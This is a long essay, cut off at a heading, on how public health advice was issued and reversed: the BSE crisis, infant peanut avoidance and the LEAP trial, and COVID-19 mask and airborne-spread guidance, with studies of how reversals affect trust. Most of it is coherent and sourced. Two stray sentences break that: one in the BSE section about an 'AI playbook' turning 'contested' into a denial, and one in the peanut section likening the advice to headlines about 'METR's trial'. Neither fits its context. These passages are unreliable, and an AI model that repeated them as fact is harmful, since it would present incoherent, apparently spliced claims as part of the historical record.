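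In 1988 ministers asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on BSE. None of its four scientists specialised in this family of diseases. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious", and that it might take a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance.

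Their optimism came mostly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People in Britain had lived alongside scrapie for more than 200 years, and there was no evidence that anyone had caught it. If BSE was scrapie that had passed to cattle through feed, people were probably safe from BSE too.

This was a reasonable guess with two weak points. BSE might not have come from scrapie, and the inquiry later concluded that it probably hadn't. Even if it had, an infection that passes through a new species can become able to infect animals it couldn't before. The working party also underestimated the epidemic. It expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle, and Britain has had more than 180,000.

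The inquiry also found a gap in the working party's recommendations. A cow can carry BSE for about five years before it looks ill. The government was already destroying visibly sick cattle on the working party's advice, but infected animals that still looked healthy were going into food. The working party advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food but recommended nothing similar for anyone else. The inquiry thought officials should have asked, when they read the report, why the precaution covered only babies.

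Southwood was also worried about medicines. Some vaccines contained serum from British cattle, and in July 1989 he wrote privately to David Tyrrell, his successor as the government's leading adviser on BSE, that he had the danger of injections "very much in mind", according to Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989*. Injecting infected material is much riskier than eating it, so the letter doesn't show that he secretly thought beef was dangerous. But the inquiry found that advisers had repeatedly toned down their assessments for fear of alarming people, and concluded that a committee should not "water down" its view of a risk for that reason, The Independent reported.

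### What happened to the warning

On 16 February 1989 Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, told the Labour MP Ron Davies that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". Thompson said in another answer that day that he had just received Southwood's report, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament.

Thompson's statement was true but gave Davies almost no information. There would have been no human cases in 1989 whether beef was harmless or deadly with a ten-year delay before the disease appeared. Someone who understood the delay would have learned nothing from the lack of cases, but most people who hear "no evidence" from a minister will assume that somebody has looked and found the food safe.

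The government published the report at the end of the month. According to Hansard, a minister gave the House of Lords both the reassuring conclusion and the warning on 28 February, but called the implications "serious" instead of "extremely serious". John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, used the same wording in the Commons on 10 March, so officials probably drafted one text for both.

On 4 April Davies asked about the danger to people from eating products of cattle that were infected but not yet visibly ill, which was where Southwood's recommendations were weakest. Hansard records a one-sentence reply from Thompson that, according to the report, BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. The report had come out less than six weeks earlier, and he left out the warning when answering the question where it mattered most.

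One missing adverb in a parliamentary answer does little harm, and few civil servants will have noticed when the AI playbook turned "contested" into a flat denial. The later changes to the government's statements about beef were much bigger. The main reason for thinking people were safe was the comparison between BSE and scrapie. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat. Scrapie wasn't known to infect cats, so the case suggested that BSE might not behave like scrapie. The government responded with stronger reassurance. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat British beef safely, including children and hospital patients. John Gummer, by then the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera.

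The inquiry found that the Meat and Livestock Commission, a public body that promoted British meat, sometimes exaggerated in its publicity. In 1993, after doctors diagnosed CJD in a second dairy farmer whose herd had had BSE, Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, repeated that beef was safe. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk". Less than four months later, he had to tell the Commons about the ten cases.

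By 1995 the claim that beef was safe was defensible only on the unspoken condition that slaughterhouses were removing the parts of the animal most likely to carry the infection.

### Precautions and their enforcement

The most important of those precautions was a ban on cattle brain, spinal cord and several other organs in human food. MacGregor had announced it on 13 June 1989, and it came into force that November. The ban went further than Southwood's working party had recommended and probably saved lives.

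But MacGregor called the ban, according to Hansard, "a matter of extreme prudence". The inquiry found that the government's presentation of the ban made it seem less important than it was, and that this affected how well people carried it out. Removing all the spinal cord from a carcass is slow, unpleasant work, and a slaughterman who had heard that the rule was an extra precaution against a remote risk had little reason to worry about the last few inches. On unannounced visits in 1995, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that others had passed as fit for people to eat.

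Some firms also used machines to strip the last scraps of meat from the backbone, and this could put spinal cord into cheap burgers and pies. Ministers stopped the practice in December 1995, the month of Dorrell's interview.

The ban on feeding cattle the remains of other cattle had similar problems. MacGregor's ministry gave the feed trade about five weeks to use up its stocks, and some sellers took longer. Mills that made cattle feed could still put the remains into pig and poultry feed, and traces got into the cattle feed. Officials had assumed that a cow would need to eat a fair amount to become infected, but later experiments showed that a peppercorn-sized piece of infected tissue was enough. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed BSE.

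Nick Brown, the Labour agriculture minister, told the Commons in February 2001 that the inquiry had found significant failures of enforcement, made worse by the "culture of deregulation" of the time (Hansard, 2001). Brown was talking about his political opponents, but he was quoting the inquiry's phrase.

It is much less clear how many people died because of weak enforcement. When the government's advisers first linked the human cases to BSE in 1996, they thought the most likely cause was beef eaten before the 1989 ban. Southwood wrote in *'Too secret...too late'* that nobody may ever know whether slack enforcement after 1989 caused even one death.

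### The scientists who disagreed

The best-known critic was Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds. In 1990 he called for the slaughter of every infected herd and said that, if the worst fears came true, Britain could "virtually lose a generation of people". That summer the Commons agriculture committee dismissed his evidence as a mixture of science and science fiction.

Lacey's colleague Stephen Dealler made a more modest argument. In *Written statement of Stephen Dealler*, prepared for a later inquiry into infected blood, Dealler (2022) recalls telling Lacey that the risk to people was uncertain, so nobody should treat it as zero. He believes the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the government's expert panel from 1990, was almost assuming the risk was zero. This is his own account, given more than 30 years later, but Southwood's report had described the uncertainty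 in much the same way.

Lacey's worst case was wrong by a very wide margin, which made it easy for MPs to reject both him and the separate point that nobody yet knew whether beef was safe. An official could have accepted Dealler's argument without believing Lacey's forecast. Outsiders also struggled to test the official view, because SEAC met in private and the agriculture ministry controlled much of the research. Southwood thought the ministry had been too anxious to keep research in-house. The inquiry recommended that advisory committees publish their advice and the reasoning behind it, which would let critics point to the step that seems wrong.

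### No plan for being wrong

The inquiry also found that the government had no plan for what to do if BSE infected people, seven years after its own advisers had warned that this would be extremely serious.

On 20 March 1996, ministers said that supervised plants would have to debone beef from cattle over 30 months old. Shops and processors didn't want it on those terms, and on 28 March ministers instead banned all meat from those cattle. Between those dates, the European Commission had banned British beef exports worldwide. Britain then had far more cattle to destroy than its plants could handle, and farmers spent the summer feeding animals they couldn't sell.

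Officials could have worked out much of this in 1990, including which animals to keep out of food, where to destroy them, how much to pay farmers and what to tell other countries. Telling the public that beef was safe made this planning harder to start. A minister who has said there is no risk can't easily ask the Treasury to fund incinerators in case there is one, and if the request leaks, newspapers will reasonably ask why a safe product needs a disaster plan. Officials who would have to write the plan may also stop seeing the need for it after hearing the reassurance often enough. The inquiry concluded that many of them hadn't seen BSE as a real threat to human life.

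Yet a plan was worth making even if the probability was low. Suppose that "most unlikely" meant one chance in a hundred, and that a good plan would have saved only a tenth of the first year's economic loss. In a 1998 study for the government, the consultants DTZ Pieda put that loss at between £740 million and £980 million. On the lower figure, a plan would have been worth up to £740,000 in 1990, enough to pay several officials for years, before counting any lives it might have saved.

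### What the government did well

The inquiry concluded that most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996 deserved credit. Government vets quickly recognised a new disease and traced it to feed within about a year. MacGregor banned the feed in July 1988, before receiving any recommendations from Southwood's working party, as he pointed out in Hansard. Although imperfect, that ban eventually ended the epidemic. The organ ban was also the government's own decision.

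In 1990 the government set up a unit in Edinburgh to watch for unusual cases of CJD. This was a sensible way to find out whether the reassuring opinion was wrong. The inquiry found that the unit had spotted the new disease and its probable link to BSE as early as anyone reasonably could. But the government had no plan for acting on bad news from the unit.

### Whether officials lied

Many people in Britain believe that ministers knew beef was dangerous and lied about it, and there is some evidence for this. For the first half of 1987, the agriculture ministry restricted what its vets could publish or tell colleagues about the new disease, partly because it was worried about exports. Brown told the Commons that ministers had known since February 1988 of some civil servants' concerns about a link with human health and hadn't told the public. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from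 early warnings* quotes an admission in an internal paper from the inquiry's files that "we cannot say there is no risk" and that the disease might cross to another species.

The agency also points out that the most protective measures would have cost the most. Ministers therefore had a strong financial reason to hope that the cheaper ones were enough.

The inquiry saw those papers and questioned the people involved, and still found that the government "did not lie". It wrote that officials felt in their "heart of hearts" that BSE would never kill anyone, even when they could see that it might. Gummer's burger also supports this, since few fathers would give a child food they believed to be deadly. The private doubts contradict the public belief less than they seem to, because someone can write in a memo that a risk isn't zero and still think it is too small to worry about, which is roughly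 what Southwood's scientists had told ministers.

The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported the inquiry's findings that the government had misled people but hadn't lied. A government can mislead people without saying anything it believes is false, by telling them only the reassuring part of what it believes. The inquiry thought ministers and officials had done this because they were preoccupied with preventing a panic over a risk they believed was remote.

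The inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, but Southwood thought it had been "too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry", and accused it of secrecy and of reading scientific advice too optimistically. He knew the ministry well, but the inquiry had criticised his own report, so he had some reason to draw attention away from it.

The evidence fits the inquiry's account better than the popular one, so a rule against lying would have changed very little. Thompson could have obeyed it and still given the same answer in April 1989. His answer would have changed if anyone quoting the working party's opinion had also been required to quote its warning.

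### The cost

When the inquiry reported, more than 80 people had died or were dying of vCJD. The British total is now 178 deaths. It may still rise a little, because a few people with a different genetic make-up could have much longer incubation periods.

Farmers and the state had to destroy more than four million cattle. DTZ Pieda found that beef sales in Britain fell by 40% as soon as the government made its announcement. The export trade, worth about £700 million a year, stopped completely, and the European Union didn't fully lift its ban until 2006.

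The effect on trust is harder to measure. According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry believed the reassurance campaign had left people feeling betrayed when the truth came out. A House of Lords committee wrote in 2000 that a series of events, "culminating in the BSE fiasco", had shaken confidence in scientific advice to government.

General polls don't show a collapse in trust. The pollster MORI found that 11% of British adults trusted ministers to tell the truth in 1993 and 12% in 1997. For civil servants, the figures were 37% and 36%. But trust in ministers was already too low to fall much further by 1993, after several years of argument about beef and many other things, and a general question about truthfulness may miss a loss of trust in what officials say about food. The 40% fall in sales is no better a measure, because people who believed the announcement also had good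 reason to stop buying beef. Researchers didn't run proper experiments on how people react when official advice changes until much later, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What changed afterwards

The biggest change was the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. The agriculture ministry had been responsible both for helping farmers sell food and for telling the public whether it was safe. The new agency took over responsibility for telling the public about safety. It answers to Parliament through health ministers and can publish the advice it gives them, so if a minister leaves out the second half of a warning, anyone can look up the original. The agriculture ministry became part of a new department in 2001, after an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease.

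Just Food reported in 2001 that the agency was giving the independent, straightforward advice people hadn't had during the BSE crisis. It was too early to know, since the agency was less than two years old and hadn't yet faced anything comparable. The same article reported that the inquiry made 167 recommendations and criticised governments for being slow to appoint expert committees, which had delayed decisions in the early days of BSE.

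It isn't clear how many officials read the BSE inquiry's report. In September 2001, according to Just Food, Ferguson-Smith complained that the people handling foot-and-mouth had overlooked its lessons and that the report risked becoming a "£26m doorstop". He thought it was too long.

Vets still look for BSE. On 9 May 2024 Scotland's chief veterinary officer confirmed a case in a cow on an Ayrshire farm, the first in the UK since 2021. The UK government's *BSE epidemiological report Scotland 2024* (2024), which is public, describes the investigation of that one cow in about 40 pages.

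## Peanuts in infancy: advice that a trial overturned

In July 1998, two years after the announcement about beef, the British government gave more cautious advice, this time about peanuts. It told families to keep peanuts away from a child until the age of three if the child's parent, brother or sister had asthma, eczema, hay fever or a similar allergic disease. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for US children's doctors, gave high-risk families similar advice in 2000. In 2015 a trial found that high-risk infants who avoided peanuts were about five times as likely to have a peanut allergy at the age of five as those who ate them.

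### The evidence behind the advice

Peanut allergy can kill, and it seemed to be getting more common. It begins with sensitisation, when the immune system starts making antibodies against peanut protein. Only some sensitised children go on to react to peanuts. It seemed to follow that a baby who wasn't exposed to peanuts couldn't become sensitised.

The British advice came from the Committee on Toxicity, a panel of scientists who assess chemicals in food. Its report *Peanut Allergy* (1998) called the data on mothers' diets "inconclusive" and the advice "precautionary". It said that pregnant and breastfeeding women in allergic families "may wish to avoid" peanuts. The advice for infants in those families was firmer, saying that peanuts "should be avoided", although the evidence on what infants themselves ate was no better.

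In the most relevant trial, one group of mothers gave up cow's milk, eggs and peanuts in late pregnancy and while breastfeeding, and their children ate no peanuts until they were three. At two, these children had less food allergy than a comparison group, but by seven the difference had disappeared. The families had avoided several foods at once, so even the temporary benefit may not have come from avoiding peanuts.

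Some of the committee's evidence suggested the opposite conclusion. Peanut allergy was rare, or rarely recognised, in Africa and Asia, and the committee thought this could be due to genes or to people developing tolerance. Many allergic children also reacted the first time they were known to have eaten peanuts, so they must have already been exposed to peanut protein in some other way, which the committee suspected was in the womb and through breast milk. But it acknowledged that there were few data on how children become tolerant, and it suggested a long-term study of whether its advice changed the number of allergies. Like the CJD unit in Edinburgh, such a study was a sensible way to find out whether the experts were wrong.

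The AAP's advice appeared in *Hypoallergenic infant formulas*, by Baker, Cochran and colleagues, a paper mainly about formula. It recommended that high-risk infants have no dairy products until age one, no eggs until two, and no peanuts, nuts or fish until three. Leo, Dean and Chan (2012), in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, compared this with the AAP's later advice and noted that the AAP had presented no evidence for those ages. The AAP itself later described the dietary recommendations as provisional, in *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008), but a parent who heard "no peanuts until three" from a doctor would not have guessed that.

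### Who followed it

The British advice applied only to families with a history of allergy. Sir Kenneth Calman, the chief medical officer who had repeated in 1993 that beef was safe, said there was "no reason" for other pregnant or nursing mothers to avoid peanuts, The Independent reported.

Many of them avoided peanuts anyway. Nutrition Insight's *Eating peanuts during pregnancy not prohibited according to medical advise* (2007) describes a study in which 65% of women stopped eating peanuts, whether or not they had allergies. In the Food Standards Agency's *An Investigation into Trends of Peanut Allergy* (2006), which followed up the committee's suggestion, 47.5% of mothers on the Isle of Wight reported avoiding peanuts completely. The House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology (2007) cited research finding that the people who passed the advice on hadn't fully explained who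 it was for. The advice reached mothers without the condition about family history, much as headlines about METR's trial left out its dates and models.

### The case for eating peanuts early

By then some allergy researchers suspected that the advice was backwards. They thought that when a baby eats a food often, the immune system comes to tolerate it, with regulatory T cells holding back the allergic response. Sensitisation, they thought, is more likely to happen through the skin, especially skin damaged by eczema, when a baby touches traces of peanut around the house. If so, keeping peanut out of a baby's diet would prevent tolerance from developing without preventing exposure through the skin. That exposure could also explain why children reacted to what seemed to be their first peanut.

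In 2008 George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and their colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. *Moving Complementary Feeding Forward* reports that 1.85% of the children in Britain had a peanut allergy, against 0.17% in Israel. At 8 to 14 months, the median Israeli infant ate 7.1 grams of peanut protein a month, the amount in about 28 grams of peanuts, while the median British infant ate none. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* reports that Israeli parents often gave their babies Bamba, a puffed corn snack with peanut butter, as one of their first solid foods.

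The two groups had similar ancestry, but Britain and Israel also differ in sunshine, infections and the rest of the diet, any of which could have contributed to the tenfold difference. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including social class and how prone the children were to allergies in general. None accounted for the gap, but they couldn't check every possible explanation.

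Comparing families within Britain would have been worse. The families most likely to avoid peanuts were those with allergies, because the government had told them to, and their children were more likely to become allergic whatever they ate. A survey would therefore have found more allergy among the avoiders even if avoidance did nothing, so giving the advice had made it harder to test by surveying families.

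### The LEAP trial

Lack's team avoided this problem by randomly assigning infants to eat or avoid peanuts. The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial enrolled 640 infants in Britain aged between 4 and 11 months, all with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* (2015) describes the design. One group ate peanut products at least three times a week, for a weekly total of 6 grams of peanut protein (about three teaspoons of peanut butter). The other group avoided peanuts until the age of five.

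Before the trial, the researchers pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract and measured the wheal, the raised bump that shows sensitisation. They left out 76 infants with a wheal above 4 millimetres, because those infants were probably already allergic. They split the rest into infants with no wheal and infants with a small one, and randomised each group separately. According to *Defining the window of opportunity and target populations to prevent peanut allergy*, each group was large enough for the researchers to draw a conclusion from it alone.

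At age five, the children ate peanut under supervision to see whether they reacted. The table covers the 628 children in the main analysis, whom *Dietary Intervention during Weaning and Development of Food Allergy* groups by skin test result.

| Skin test at the start | Children | Allergic at five, avoided peanuts | Allergic at five, ate peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheal | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
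| Wheal of 1 to 4 mm | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% |

For every seven high-risk infants who ate peanuts instead of avoiding them, one fewer had a peanut allergy at age five. Among infants with a small wheal, there was one fewer allergy for every four who ate peanuts. Those infants were already sensitised, so a cautious doctor in 2000 would probably have been especially keen to keep peanuts away from them.

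Random assignment made worried parents, bad eczema, allergic relatives and anything nobody had thought to measure about equally common in both groups. The researchers counted children in their assigned group even if the family hadn't kept to the diet. Otherwise, a child who reacted to peanuts and stopped eating them could have dropped out of the peanut group's results, making early eating look safer than it was. Parents knew whether they were feeding their baby peanut butter, but that knowledge is much less likely to affect the result of a supervised test than a parent's memory of a rash.

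It was still possible that eating peanuts regularly suppressed the allergy only while the child kept eating them. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that in a follow-up called LEAP-On, the children went without peanuts for a year, and those who had eaten them since infancy stayed protected.

LEAP didn't test infants at ordinary risk, smaller amounts of peanut, or what mothers eat in pregnancy. Another British trial, EAT, gave six allergenic foods to babies from the general population. *Moving Complementary Feeding Forward* reports that EAT found protection in high-risk subgroups, which is weaker support for feeding peanuts early to everyone.

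### Seven years without a replacement

The old advice was withdrawn well before LEAP's results were published. In 2007, while the trial was under way, Lack told the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology that the government's advice might be increasing the number of allergies. John Warner, a professor who had been involved in the 1998 decision, told the committee that it had relied on "indirect evidence rather than direct evidence". The committee recommended withdrawing the advice immediately.

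Withdrawing the advice took about two years. The Food Standards Agency commissioned a review of the research in September 2007, and the toxicity committee agreed a new statement in October 2008, according to the Committee on Toxicity's *Annual Report 2008*. That December, the agency's board recommended changing the advice because the evidence no longer supported it, Nutrition Insight reported. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* dates the withdrawal to 2009.

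The AAP moved faster, replacing its 2000 statement in January 2008 with a report that found no convincing evidence that delaying peanuts beyond four to six months prevented allergies. But the report didn't recommend an age for starting them, so parents who asked could learn only that the old advice had no good evidence behind it. US government-sponsored guidelines in 2010 gave no prevention strategy either. Their successor, *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (2017), attributes this to a lack of definitive studies.

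In 2013, the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology published *Primary prevention allergic disease through nutrition*, which gave practical advice on introducing allergenic foods because no formal recommendations existed. Firm advice to feed high-risk infants peanuts early came only after LEAP, in the 2015 consensus statement. The 2017 *Addendum guidelines* extended early introduction to infants without eczema or food allergies, who could have peanut foods along with other solids. There was less evidence for this group, and the guidelines relied partly on the expectation that tolerance works the same way in all infants.

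It is hard to blame the AAP for its silence in 2008. Advice to start peanuts early, based on a comparison between two countries, would again have relied on indirect evidence. But the AAP could have told parents that a trial was under way and that, until the results came out, there was no known reason to delay peanuts.

### How quickly doctors and parents changed

In 2010, more than two years after the AAP dropped its old advice, Leo and colleagues surveyed paediatricians and dietitians in British Columbia. Most dietitians recommended no delay for allergenic foods, while paediatricians were more likely to recommend delaying peanuts and eggs. Leo and colleagues attributed this to paediatricians knowing less about the new guidance. The survey may exaggerate the difference, because paediatricians answered on paper and could tick several foods, while the dietitians' online form accepted only one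 answer. But 94.5% of the paediatricians didn't tell pregnant women to avoid peanuts, so their advice wasn't all outdated. Some may have kept recommending the old age for infants because they had no new one to recommend.

Some doctors still favoured delay long after LEAP. In *Clinically Relevant Topics and New Tendencies in Childhood Nutrition*, a 2024 survey of Spanish paediatricians, 77.4% agreed that there was no good evidence for delaying allergenic foods in healthy infants. Yet 58.9% supported delay for children with a history of asthma, food allergy or a tendency to allergies, who more closely resemble the infants in the trial. Some of these doctors may have been thinking of foods to which a child already reacted. Doctors over 55 were more likely to favour delay than younger ones, many of whom will have trained after the advice changed.

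Parents in Australia changed much more. After new national guidelines recommended introducing allergenic foods early, about three times as many infants started on peanuts as in 2007–2011, according to *Moving Complementary Feeding Forward*. This suggests people respond better to "start now" than to "there is no need to wait", although the trial's results were in the news at around the same time and may also have influenced parents.

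### Allergy rates since the reversal

The American Academy of Pediatrics reported in October 2025 that peanut allergy among US children aged 0 to 3 had fallen by 27.2% after the 2015 guidance. The study used medical records of 38,594 children from before the guidance, 46,680 from after it, and 39,594 from after the 2017 guidelines.

The timing of the fall fits the change in advice, and LEAP gives a good reason to expect a fall. But the study compared children born in different years, so anything else that changed could have contributed. For instance, if doctors became less likely to test infants who had never reacted to peanuts, they would have recorded fewer allergies even if just as many children were allergic. The fall is also much smaller than the 81% reduction in LEAP, which isn't surprising, since many families won't have followed the advice and some infants are allergic before they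 first eat peanut.

A Melbourne study published in November 2026 found that children born after the advice changed had 31% less food allergy by the age of six than those born before, mostly because fewer were allergic to peanuts and cashews, according to Khusainov's *Арахис и яйцо в первый год жизни*. The new advice doesn't obviously explain the fall in cashew allergies, because it was mainly about peanuts and eggs. Parents may have become more relaxed about all nuts, or something other than the advice may have contributed. About one in 50 American children still has a peanut allergy, according to CBS News' *Peanut allergy study finds babies should be retested*. That is roughly the same share as in 2010, but many of today's schoolchildren were babies before 2015.

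The old advice can't have started the rise in peanut allergy in Britain. The House of Lords committee cited a threefold increase in sensitisation between children born in 1989 and those born in 1994–1996, all before the advice. Few British babies ate peanuts anyway; in a 1986 survey that the toxicity committee used, only 3.4% of infants aged 6 to 12 months had any. The advice probably caused some allergies by discouraging families who would otherwise have given their babies peanuts, but nobody can say how many.

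### Whether the reversal cost trust

There is little sign that the AAP or the British committee lost trust when they reversed their advice to parents about peanuts, but there is also very little evidence. No survey seems to have measured trust in either body before and after the change.

The Australian increase is the best indirect evidence that parents still trusted official feeding advice, since parents who had stopped believing it would be unlikely to have given their babies a food they had learned to fear. But they may have trusted their own doctor or news reports about the trial more than the body that wrote the guidelines.

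The damage was probably small. LEAP's result was large and easy to explain, so parents didn't have to take the new advice on authority. The British committee had called its original advice precautionary, which made it easier to drop without embarrassment. The AAP has also been open about its change of mind. On its page for parents, *Peanut Allergies What You Should Know About the Latest Research*, it states what it recommended in 2000 before explaining the new advice. British ministers had a much harder task in 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe.

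Some parents kept peanuts from a high-risk baby, as advised, and now have an allergic teenager. They have the most reason to feel let down, and figures on how many new parents follow the new advice don't include them.

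## Masks and airborne spread in COVID-19, and what changed advice does to trust

Britain took more than a decade to reverse its official advice on peanuts. In 2020, the United States reversed its advice on face masks in five weeks, while the public was following the news closely. The World Health Organization (WHO) took much longer to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. This time, researchers ran experiments on how such changes affect trust.

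### The mask advice

On 29 February 2020, US Surgeon General Jerome Adams, who spoke for the government on public health, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended cloth masks in April, and the WHO followed in June.

| Date in 2020 | Who | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February | Surgeon General | Masks are "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" |
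| 3 April | CDC | Wear cloth coverings in public "where other social distancing measures are difficult to maintain" |
| 6 April | WHO | There is "currently no evidence" that masks protect healthy people in the community |
| 5 June | WHO | Governments "should encourage the general public to wear masks in specific situations" |

Adams's claim went well beyond the evidence. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* (Xiao, Shiu and colleagues, 2020) had pooled randomised trials of masks against flu. The mask groups caught flu 22% less often, but the plausible effects ranged from a 49% reduction to a 20% increase, so it would have been fair to say that nobody knew whether masks helped.

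Adams was open about his worry over supplies, warning in the same message that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get masks. Many people asked why doctors needed something that didn't work. A nurse spends hours close to sick patients and is trained to fit a tight mask, but that is hard to explain in a tweet. That June, Anthony Fauci, who ran the US infectious disease institute, told the news site TheStreet that the shortage had been a reason for the early advice. Officials could have asked people to leave masks for hospitals, which would have been honest and just as reasonable if masks worked well.

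Officials had also assumed, largely from experience with other respiratory diseases, that people mainly spread the virus when they were ill. On that assumption, someone who felt well had little reason to wear a mask. The CDC changed its advice because of new evidence that people without symptoms were infecting others, not because of a new trial of masks. It recommended cloth masks, which left medical masks for hospitals.

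The WHO was more candid in its June guidance, when it recommended masks but admitted that there was still no direct evidence from healthy people during this pandemic. The best evidence came later, from a trial with about 342,000 adults in Bangladesh, reported in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave out and promoted free masks in randomly chosen villages. Mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9%. Adams was wrong to rule out a benefit, but promoting masks also helped less than many people came to believe.

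### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The WHO's mistake about airborne spread is clearer, and it took longer to correct.

| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | WHO | "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" |
| 6 July 2020 | 239 scientists | "It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission" |
| 9 July 2020 | WHO | Short-range spread by aerosols in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
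| 30 April 2021 | WHO | Aerosols can "remain suspended in the air or travel farther than 1 metre" |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO | Uses the term "long-range airborne transmission" for one way the virus spreads |
| 18 April 2024 | WHO and four regional and national agencies | New shared term, "infectious respiratory particles" |

The post was based on an old rule about droplets. Medical textbooks divided what people breathe out into droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and aerosols, which float. They put the boundary at 5 micrometres (five thousandths of a millimetre), but it should have been nearer 100. A 100-micrometre droplet falls from head height in about six seconds. The speed at which a small droplet falls rises roughly with the square of its diameter, so a 5-micrometre droplet, which is 20 times narrower, falls about 400 times more slowly and takes over half an hour,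 even in still air.

In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced the error partly to tuberculosis research. Five micrometres mattered for tuberculosis because only particles smaller than that get deep enough into the lungs to start the infection. Later writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air.

The evidence from patients against airborne spread was weak. In a briefing published around the same time as the post, the WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases in which nobody had reported airborne spread. But investigators who mainly trace close contacts will find few infections among anyone else. Infection at close range doesn't rule out aerosols either, since they are thickest near the person breathing them out, like cigarette smoke. The briefing had much the same weakness as the British minister's "no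 evidence" statement about beef in 1989.

Better evidence came almost at once from a choir rehearsal held in Washington State on 10 March, where one person with symptoms had apparently infected 52 of the 60 others. That is hard to explain if the virus spreads only in droplets that fall within two metres. In early April, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, and a group of colleagues raised the problem with the WHO. She and Donald Milton then wrote the July appeal that 239 scientists supported.

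A shortage of respirators may also have influenced the WHO's wording. Hospitals normally give staff tight-fitting respirators for airborne diseases, and in March 2020 there weren't nearly enough of them. That gave the WHO a reason to be careful with the word "airborne", but it doesn't prove that the shortage changed what the WHO said.

On the most charitable reading, the WHO was using "airborne" in a narrow technical sense, for diseases such as measles that spread easily over long distances. Most readers of the post probably took it to mean that they couldn't catch COVID-19 from the air in a room. Someone who believed that had no reason to open a window. The 2024 agreement dropped the 5-micrometre boundary and described particles from fine mist to visible drops as one range of sizes. The agencies distinguished between breathing particles in and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth,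 but called both "through the air". They didn't agree on what protection hospitals should use.

In late 2022, more than two and a half years after the WHO's social media post, its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, told *Science* that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

### Reminding people that advice has changed

In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested whether reminding people of these reversals reduced their trust in the agencies. In October 2020, 190 people in Canada and 110 in the United States read four short passages on masks, symptomless spread, distancing and children. Some read a version stressing that the advice had stayed the same, and others read one stressing that it had changed. Both versions of the mask passage could be true, because "months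 ago" could mean March, when officials advised against masks, or May, when they recommended them.

On a seven-point scale, people who read about changes rated the expertise of health authorities 0.47 points lower and that of scientists 0.44 points lower. They also rated scientists 0.36 points less trustworthy. They rated health authorities 0.31 points less trustworthy, but that difference could just about have been chance. Canadians became less keen to download a contact-tracing app, though Americans didn't, and neither group changed its mind about vaccination.

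In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, half first received a 98-word message explaining that science is a process of discovery, so an authority that always follows the best evidence will eventually change its recommendations. The table shows the average ratings afterwards.

| Rating of health authorities | Advice stayed the same | Advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, no forewarning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
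| Trustworthiness, forewarning | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Expertise, no forewarning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, forewarning | 5.01 | 5.09 |

Reminders of change lowered trust by about a quarter of the usual spread in people's answers when people had not been forewarned, but made no clear difference when they had. Intentions to get vaccinated followed the same pattern.

When the advice then stayed the same, however, people who had read the forewarning gave the authorities lower ratings for expertise than people who hadn't. An institution can't know which of its statements will change, so it has to weigh the two outcomes. Based on the average ratings, a forewarning would improve perceived trustworthiness if the advice had at least a 40% chance of changing, and perceived expertise if the chance was above about 60%. These figures are rough because they come from one experiment and some of the differences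 behind them could be due to chance.

The message also came from researchers, and Gretton and colleagues point out that it might sound like an excuse coming from an official who was about to change the advice. Their study had no neutral group, so the gap could partly reflect a benefit of hearing that advice was consistent.

Other studies suggest that changing advice doesn't always reduce trust. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, review an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which changing the recommended course of antibiotics didn't affect how credible people found doctors or medical experts. That result may not apply to masks, because almost everyone had an opinion about them by late 2020, while most people probably have no strong feelings about antibiotic courses. In another study in the review, conflicting messages about red meat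 and cancer reduced trust in scientists. The effect was stronger when researchers or findings disagreed than when one source changed its guidance.

### Admitting uncertainty at the start

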